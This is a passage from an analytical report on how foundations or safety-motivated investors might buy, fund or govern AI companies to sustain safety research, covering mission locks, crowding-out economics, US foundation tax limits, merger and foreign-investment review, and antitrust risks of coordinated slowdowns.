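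The changes in management are better evidence of Schwarz's power than the change of strategy. Andrulis had defended the new strategy, arguing that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, so Aleph Alpha might have changed strategy without pressure from Schwarz. Still, Schwarz owned a fifth of the company, evidently helped to redirect it, and outlasted its founder. Schwarz had an easier task than a safety-motivated shareholder would have, because the other investors could also expect to profit from what Schwarz wanted.

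### Sovereignty safeguards as a model

A mission lock is a legal or contractual term that makes a company's stated purpose hard to change or ignore. Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere could provide a model, although the merger protects digital sovereignty (the aim behind Cohere's "sovereign AI") rather than safety.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) promise to keep research centres and leadership roles in both Canada and Germany, and to make Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office a research centre. They also promise "safeguards and oversight mechanisms" to reinforce operational control, accountability and compliance with the law. On paper, these promises are weak protection against later changes, because the companies do not name anyone who could veto a change or specify a penalty for breaking the promises.

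Customers may strengthen Cohere's commitment to sovereign AI. The Decoder reports that Germany plans to be a major early customer and to favour sovereign AI in public purchasing, and Aleph Alpha already has contracts with the federal digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg. Cohere would risk losing these customers if it moved their sensitive data abroad against their wishes. Germany and Canada also have laws on handling such data. A customer can check much of this by asking where the servers are and who can open the files.

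A government might help a safety mission last by buying only from developers that let a public institute test each model before release. The contract could let the government stop paying if the developer refused a test or gave safety research less than an agreed share of its computing power in any quarter. The developer would then lose revenue if its managers abandoned the mission.

A customer enforces only what it wants. Germany wants sovereignty, so its business supports Cohere's stated purpose, while the Pentagon's business gave Google a reason to drop its limits on military use. Governments also change, and a new one might prefer a cheaper or more powerful model to a safer one, so a safety mission that depended on a single government customer would last only as long as that government's interest in safety.

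### Groups that tried to live from safety work

EleutherAI turned towards safety without a new owner. Volunteers started it in 2020 to build open alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-3, using processors lent by the cloud company CoreWeave. Other organisations later began releasing large open models, and EleutherAI put more effort into interpretability and alignment. In 2023 it became a non-profit research institute with donations from companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. The change was fairly easy because the members wanted it and had no product revenue to give up, which is not true of the companies an investor would usually consider buying.

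Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, helped start Conjecture in London in 2022. The for-profit company planned to fund alignment research with money from technology investors and, eventually, from products. It began with several lines of research, then in 2023 concentrated on building AI systems whose reasoning people could follow. It also launched a speech transcription app that year. Investors' money let Conjecture start faster than grants might have, but it also gave the company a reason to develop products alongside its research.

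AISafety.com had far less money. Its founder, Søren Elverlin, put in about $55,000 and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave $50,000. Elverlin had left a job in software development to use GPT-3 to automate office work for companies. He explains in *Retrospective* that he wanted data for alignment research in return. He thought GPT-3's failures at some office tasks might show that language models in general could not reason strategically.

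The start-up found one customer, which paid $1,300 a month for a tool that checked Word documents. A year of fees would come to $15,600, less than a third of the grant. The customer was satisfied, but the project produced none of the data that Elverlin wanted. A larger project to sort and answer emails might have produced it, but the customer's own automation department began a competing project, and Elverlin concluded that the customer would choose that instead.

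Elverlin stopped after 18 months. Microsoft was preparing to put language models into its Office software, which would have made it hard for his company to earn a profit. Tests with GPT-4 also indicated that the failures he had hoped to study came from GPT-3's limited abilities. The business and the research failed at about the same time, for largely separate reasons. Elverlin had also kept the company quiet to avoid encouraging capabilities research, which made it harder to find investors and customers. It was a tiny venture with an inexperienced founder, so it is weak evidence about larger companies, but it illustrates how a paying customer can be happy with work that adds nothing to safety research.

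Supporters of for-profit safety work see revenue as protection against the loss of a donor. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* notes that the FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed. It also quotes an argument that a business quickly learns from its customers whether its work is useful, while a non-profit can spend a year on something that only sounds good to funders.

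Consulting is one way to earn money without selling the research. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* comes from a consultancy that invites engineers to do client work, most of it not yet about alignment, and hopes to launch alignment companies from within the business. The paper acknowledges that organisations can drift from alignment to capabilities. It adds that investors with long time horizons would help, because founders focus on what their investors watch. Consulting income leaves managers free to choose their research, but every year they must decide again whether to spend the profits on it.

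### Safety and security start-ups bought by larger firms

Several large security companies have bought start-ups that protect AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. These start-ups sold tools that find weaknesses in models or block malicious instructions, so the buyers could add the tools to their existing products.

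At least some of the research continued. In January 2025 Cisco's researchers, including people from Robust Intelligence, worked with the University of Pennsylvania to test R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All 50 harmful requests they tried got past its safeguards. Cisco had an interest in publishing this result because it sells protection against such failures.

These purchases are encouraging for research that helps sell a product. They are much less informative about research on dangers that current customers don't face, because none of the three buyers had to give up revenue to keep the start-up's mission.

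### When outside money replaces a company's own

Commercial demand can sustain a mission, but it may also make a safety-motivated investor's money unnecessary. AI companies already have reasons to fund safety research, because it protects their reputation and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. A company that cares only about profit will therefore fund safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If an outsider pays for some of the same work, the company can cut its own safety spending and use the savings elsewhere.

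Suppose a company has $100 million to divide. Let *s* be its spending on safety and *c* its spending on capabilities, both in millions of dollars, and suppose the company earns, also in millions,

10 × ln(*s*) + 90 × ln(*c*)

Because of the logarithms, each extra dollar earns less than the one before. The last dollar earns 10/*s* on safety and 90/*c* on capabilities. These returns are equal when the company spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on capabilities.

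Now suppose a donor pays for $5 million of safety research that the company would otherwise have done itself. The total budget is then $105 million, and managers still want a tenth of it to go to safety, so they cut the company's own safety spending to $5.5 million. Total safety spending rises by only $0.5 million, and the other $4.5 million of the donor's money in effect goes to capabilities.

| Outside funding | Company's own safety spending | Total safety spending | Capabilities spending |
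|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| $5 million for work the company would have done | $5.5 million | $10.5 million | $94.5 million |
| $5 million, half of it for such work | $7.75 million | $12.75 million | $92.25 million |
| $5 million for work with no commercial value | $10 million | $15 million | $90 million |
| $50 million for work the company values | $0 | $50 million | $100 million |

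A very large gift adds to safety research even if the company cuts its own safety spending to zero. A donor giving less should choose work that the company has no commercial reason to pay for, such as alignment methods for systems far more capable than today's, or ways to check that countries comply with an AI treaty. Reducing harmful answers from a current chatbot is a poor choice because a developer may well do the same work within months.

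An owner can do better than a donor. In the example, ordering the company to move $1 million from capabilities to safety would reduce its earnings by only about $50,000, because the last dollar spent on each was earning about the same. The first steps towards safety are therefore cheap for someone who can give orders, and an investor with some influence might persuade the company to take them.

Larger shifts toward safety cost more and are harder to maintain. Moving $10 million would cost the company about $3.7 million in earnings. Managers would also have more reason to reverse a larger shift, since they could gain about 10 cents for every dollar they moved back with $11 million going to safety, but more than 60 cents with $20 million. The further a new mission departs from what is profitable, the more it needs a safeguard that keeps managers from reversing it.

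Real budgets are less precise than this. Managers don't know how much an extra dollar of spending would earn, and many can't move money quickly between teams. Some managers also care about safety for its own sake. People who care about catastrophic risks may do the same commercial work better, for example by fixing a dangerous tendency instead of training a model to hide it. So outside money probably replaces less of a company's own spending than the example implies, but it replaces the most where the research is most useful to the business.

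Competition affects the balance too. Economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University have modelled a race to build AGI in which resources that firms spend on moving faster cannot go to safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this choice may depend as much on economics as on technology. In the example above, a rival close behind would make capabilities spending more valuable and so reduce the safety share, even if the owner's intentions had not changed.

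A serious accident can have the opposite effect. If the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had doubled the commercial value of safety research in the example, the company would have raised its own safety spending from $10 million to about $18 million, and an investor would be wrong to take credit for the increase. The same reasoning leads some people to worry that preventing small, visible incidents reduces the pressure on companies and governments to prepare for larger ones. But leaving known problems unfixed to keep people alarmed would be dangerous, since nobody can be sure that the next incident will be small.

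### What helps a mission last

A mission is more likely to last if its funding does not depend on each year's budget. A customer can provide such funding for research that improves a product. For other research, an endowment is safer. If 60 researchers cost $1 million a year each, as in the earlier comparison with direct hiring, and the endowment can spend 4% of its value a year, it needs $1.5 billion. The buyer would have to find this in addition to the price of the company. Yearly grants need much less money at the start, but they can stop without warning, as happened when the Future Fund collapsed.

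Leaders who want the change matter too, because they make hundreds of decisions that no contract covers. EleutherAI's members chose their new direction, and Hassabis spent years seeking more independence for DeepMind. But well-intentioned leaders can also have aims that compete with the mission. Mallaby told Axios that the usual criticism of Hassabis is that his desire to win the AI race distorts DeepMind's mission. People who agree with a commitment may also be unwilling to defend it. One DeepMind researcher who campaigned to keep the company from supporting autonomous weapons asked many respected senior people to act, and nearly all declined.

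A new owner can appoint committed leaders, but they will eventually leave. A trust like Anthropic's could help choose their successors. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it wanted Demis Hassabis enough to accept terms it disliked. A buyer would have less reason to make such concessions to a company whose founders had already left.

The third condition is that an outside party can enforce the commitment. DeepMind's health panel could criticise Google but could not stop it. A stronger arrangement would give a separate foundation the right to see the company's figures and to sue, and its own budget for lawyers. Suppose a safety-motivated owner later sold the company on condition that the buyer spend at least $60 million a year on safety research. If the buyer spent only $40 million one year, it would have to pay the missing $20 million to an independent laboratory that the foundation chose.

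## Legal limits and risks of the deals themselves

Suppose an American private foundation wants to buy a language-model company for $2.5 billion and turn it towards safety research. Before making an offer, it has to check whether tax law lets it own the company. It then has to win over the company's directors, and several governments may have to approve the sale.

### What a foundation may own

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. In 1969 Congress limited how much of a business such a foundation could own. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, Congress wanted to stop people from keeping control of a company by moving it into a foundation.

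The basic limit is 20% of a company's voting stock, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*. Shares held by the foundation's managers, its large donors and their families count toward the limit. If the main donor owns 8% of the company, the foundation can own at most 12%. The limit rises to 35% if someone unconnected with the foundation effectively controls the company.

A foundation above the limit owes a yearly tax of 10% of the value of its excess shares. If it still hasn't sold them when the tax authority formally demands the tax, it owes a further 200% of their value. The foundation in the example would hold excess shares worth $2 billion, or 80% of the company, so it would owe $200 million a year, plus another $4 billion if it didn't sell in time. Foundations that receive shares as a gift have time to sell them before the tax applies, but foundations that buy shares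 don't.

Changing a company's governance can also put a foundation over the limit, because the law measures voting stock by the power to elect directors. In an example from the Treasury regulations, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, a foundation that owns a fifth of a class of shares electing three of eight directors holds 7.5% of the voting stock. By the same method, a private foundation that owned all of a class like Anthropic's Class T, which elects four of seven directors, would hold about 57%. The tax might still be small, since such shares have little financial value.

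GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* lists several exceptions to the limit. Treasury regulations add that investments made mainly for a charitable purpose do not count towards it.

| Way to own more | Main condition | Difficulty for a safety-motivated buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | The foundation's managers, large donors and their families hold no more than 20% of the votes | The shares bring no say in the company |
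| A business related to the foundation's purpose | The work itself must serve that purpose, whatever happens to the profits | Selling ordinary software may not qualify |
| A program-related investment | The main aim is charitable, and making money is not a significant aim | The foundation can't also plan to profit |
| A company received as a gift | The foundation holds all the voting stock, bought none of it and receives the profits | Someone else has to buy the company first |

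A foundation that fully redirected the company would have a good argument under the exception for related businesses. But when it first took ownership, most of the staff would still be building products. It might do better to buy only the research team and its software, and let another owner take the products.

Program-related investments suit a purchase made purely for safety, but not the 2022 suggestion that buying start-ups could be profitable, or Jaan Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and giving away the proceeds. A foundation that buys AI shares for profit must treat them as an ordinary investment. If the investment is reckless enough to endanger its charitable work, the foundation owes a tax of 10% of the amount invested each year.

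A rich donor could also buy the company and give it to the foundation. The donor and the donor's family could not then work for the company or sit on its board. Most of the foundation's directors would also have to be people who do not run the company, which would rule out an overlap like the one between the boards of OpenAI and its Foundation. A donor who kept the company would avoid all these limits, but would get no charitable tax deduction for the price.

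Under the regulations, a foundation that later sells its shares in the company still counts as their owner if it stops the buyer from freely using or reselling them. A mission lock imposed on the buyer might count as such a restriction, depending on its terms. Writing the mission into the company's charter before the sale would probably be safer.

### The seller's board

Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, Delaware courts have expected directors who sell control of an ordinary company for cash to seek the best price reasonably available. If the foundation bid $2.2 billion and a chipmaker bid $2.5 billion, the directors would struggle to justify choosing the foundation for its safety plans. They could choose the lower bid if the chipmaker's deal seemed likely to fail, for instance because competition officials might block it.

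Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to accept a lower bid, as the Delaware decision of July 2026 showed. But they might also use this freedom to reject the foundation's bid if the company's stated purpose was to make AI widely available and the foundation planned to restrict it.

In a 2008 case about the telephone company BCE, the Supreme Court of Canada held that directors owe their duty to the corporation and may consider the interests of employees, creditors and others as well as shareholders. A Canadian board such as Cohere's may therefore have more room than an ordinary Delaware board to accept a lower bid.

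The foundation should also try to buy every share. If outsiders kept 10% of an ordinary company, they could sue when the new owner cancelled a profitable product to pay for research that would never earn anything. Turning the company into a public benefit corporation would reduce this risk, but full ownership nearly removes it.

### Review of foreign buyers

A foreign buyer may have to go through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews deals for risks to national security. An American foundation buying an American company can skip this process. The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. The committee can also approve a deal with conditions, such as keeping certain data in the country.

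The committee can review some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, an observer's seat or access to non-public technical information. A safety-motivated investor wants these rights, so a foreign one such as Tallinn could face a review that a purely passive shareholder would avoid.

American buyers can face government review when they buy companies abroad. Canada can review the purchase of a company such as Cohere on national security grounds, and Britain requires advance notice of many purchases of more than 25% of an AI company. A government that relies on a company for sovereign AI may dislike a buyer who wants the company's engineers to stop serving customers, even if the buyer comes from a friendly country.

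### Merger review and the Hugging Face inquiry

Buyers must usually notify US competition officials before a deal worth more than roughly $130 million and wait while the officials decide whether to investigate. The main legal question is whether the deal may substantially reduce competition. A foundation with no AI business would normally face little legal risk, since buying one language-model company would leave the number of competitors unchanged. Shutting down the company's products afterwards would be harder to justify if the foundation's main donor owned shares in a rival.

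Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face shows that officials can question a deal even when the two companies do different things. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". Officials also asked about Hugging Face's competitors and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals or gain leverage, according to the Reuters report, which NDTV carried as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

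Nvidia could make models run best on its own chips, or give those chips a better place on the site. Developers who wanted to reach Hugging Face's users would have a reason to design for Nvidia's hardware, and other chipmakers would lose business. The harm would depend on how easily developers could move to another host, which is presumably why officials asked about competitors. The inquiry is part of a years-long investigation of Nvidia and may not lead to a lawsuit.

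A buyer cannot safely avoid merger review by hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying it. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its 2025 deal with Groq this way to escape scrutiny, and may fine Nvidia, according to Reuters. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* reports that Nvidia later paid $6 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Poolside and hired 109 of its staff. A foundation that copied this structure would have a better reason for it, but should still ask officials whether they regard the deal as a merger.

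The inquiry could end up strengthening Nvidia's promises to keep Hugging Face open. US courts and officials have lately preferred to set rules for a company's conduct rather than break it up, as The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains. In a case about Google's advertising technology, a judge refused in September to order a sale and instead imposed rules with six years of outside oversight. A similar settlement would give Nvidia's promises a fixed term and someone to check them. At present they depend heavily on Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November over his private life and returned eleven days later, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie im Fokus*. Even if federal regulators approve the merger, state attorneys general can sue to block it.

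### Dangerous models on a host

A safety-motivated owner of Hugging Face could refuse to host models that would substantially help people build weapons or attack computer systems. It could also delay a new model until testers had examined it, or require users to prove their identity before downloading it. The owner would affect models from many developers at once, which the buyer of a single developer could not do.

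The number of models makes this difficult. Hugging Face's users had shared at least 3 million models by September 2026, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. If a basic test cost $100 (an invented price), testing all of them would cost $300 million, about twice Hugging Face's annual revenue. The owner would have to concentrate on the most capable models and altered versions of them. Refusing a model would do more to stop casual misuse than to stop a well-organised group, because the owner could not recall copies that people had already downloaded and a determined user could look for the model on another site.

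Many users would object if the owner removed models. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face itself joined Microsoft, Meta and others in signing a July 2026 letter that urged the US government not to limit open models unduly. Researchers also use flawed models to study what makes them dangerous. If the owner held shares in a developer such as Anthropic, rivals would object too, because removing a free competing model could raise the value of those shares.

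Huang's critics and a safety-motivated owner's critics would thus both worry that one company could decide which models reach developers. An owner could partly address this by publishing the tests a model must pass, applying them to its own models and letting an outside panel hear appeals. But publishing detailed tests would help anyone trying to hide a model's dangerous ability, and a panel could take weeks to decide while the model spread elsewhere.

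### Agreements between competitors

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research caught up. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then common limits for developers in democratic countries, and finally a global agreement. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day.

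Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages. As an invented example, if a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each, one year's damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling.

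Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

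*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself. To win, they would need to show that the companies made an agreement rather than just reaching similar views in public. The talks that OpenAI confirmed may matter more for proving an agreement than the essay does, depending on what the companies discussed.

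If a court did find an agreement, the outcome would depend heavily on which legal test it applied. Courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. For cooperation with a legitimate purpose, they use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement that a court treated as a bare limit on output. The law firm contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research plan is much safer legally, but the companies would still be racing each other.

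US officials have been sceptical of a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. But the Justice Department has invited AI companies to discuss their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model. In that statement, the government reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other about ways to get past safeguards, but agreeing on release dates would be much riskier.

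Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that if officials let safety excuse a loss of competition, other social goals could become excuses too. Guidance would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit, but private plaintiffs like these subscribers could still sue.

### One investor in several developers

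An investor with shares in two developers could bring about the same kind of agreement between them. If the investor learned at one company's board meeting that it would delay a model, and then persuaded the other company to delay too, a court might find that all three had taken part in the agreement. US law also bars one person from serving as a director of two large competing corporations, and officials have applied this rule to investors that put different people on the two boards.

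The investor's finances can raise suspicion even without such messages. Suppose a delay costs one developer $100 million and its rival gains $60 million of that. An investor who owns 5% of only the first company loses $5 million, while one who owns 5% of both loses 5% × ($100 million − $60 million), or $2 million. Owning both reduces the investor's loss from caution, which is attractive to someone who fears a race. Competition officials may dislike it because the investor also has less to gain from either company competing hard.

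Many small investors own shares in competing companies without legal trouble. US law is more lenient with people who buy shares only as an investment, and it exempts many of their purchases of up to 10% of a company's shares from the notice that buyers must give before large deals. An investor who buys shares to influence safety policy may not qualify for that exemption.

Such an investor can reduce the risk by making separate requests to each company and keeping each company's plans confidential. Asking both to let outsiders test their models is fairly safe, but it is dangerous to tell each company that the other will delay if it does. However, that promise is what a developer most needs if it fears losing its lead by slowing down alone.

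### Incentives that a purchase creates

Even a lawful purchase can encourage behaviour that the buyer wants to prevent. Suppose a risky AI start-up costs its founders and early investors $10 million and has a 10% chance of selling for $80 million. The expected return is $8 million, so they don't start it. If a safety-motivated buyer adds another 5% chance of a sale at the same price, the expected return rises to $12 million and the company becomes worth starting. Most founders attracted by this added chance would never sell to the buyer, and some would continue capabilities research.

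The buyer could publish its conditions in advance and refuse to consider companies founded after a certain date or with a poor safety record. But a fixed date would prevent the buyer from repeating a successful purchase with start-ups founded later. Founders can also do just enough safety work to meet the conditions, and the buyer will be tempted to make an exception when an especially dangerous company comes up for sale.

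A buyer known to have $1 billion and a strong interest in three companies will also pay more than an anonymous one. To limit this, the buyer could set a maximum price before talks begin and negotiate with all three, so that each seller knows the buyer has alternatives. This works poorly if only one company has the team the buyer wants. Using an agent to hide the buyer's identity might keep the price down for a while, but it is hard to combine with published conditions, and staff who later learned of the secrecy might trust their new owner less.

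The sellers can use the proceeds to start another company. If the founders owned 20% of a company sold for $2.5 billion, they would receive $500 million, more than investors have put into AI21 Labs in total. A buyer can ask them not to compete for a few years, and even California enforces reasonable non-compete terms against owners who sell their business. But the engineers would remain free to join a new company, and the outside investors, who would receive the other $2 billion, could fund it.

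Milestone payments can hold back some of this money and give the sellers a reason to make the new mission work. The buyer might pay 60% of the price upfront and the rest over three years, but only if at least 30% of the company's computing power went to safety research. Sellers who thought a later payment of $40 million had a 70% chance of arriving would value it at $28 million, and might ask for $12 million more upfront to compensate for the risk. Founders who still ran the company could relabel product work as safety research to earn the payment. If they had left, they would depend on the new owner to meet the target, even though the owner would save money by missing it.

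A purchase can also give the company an unearned reputation for safety. Customers and recruits may take the foundation's name as proof that the company's models are safe, much as Benjamin Hoffman feared that donors would misread Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The foundation could publish its conditions, its staff's personal and financial ties to the company, and yearly figures on the work done. But after spending $2.5 billion, it would be embarrassed to announce that the plan had failed. An outside auditor with a fixed term and the right to publish without permission would be more believable, though many customers would still see only the foundation's name.
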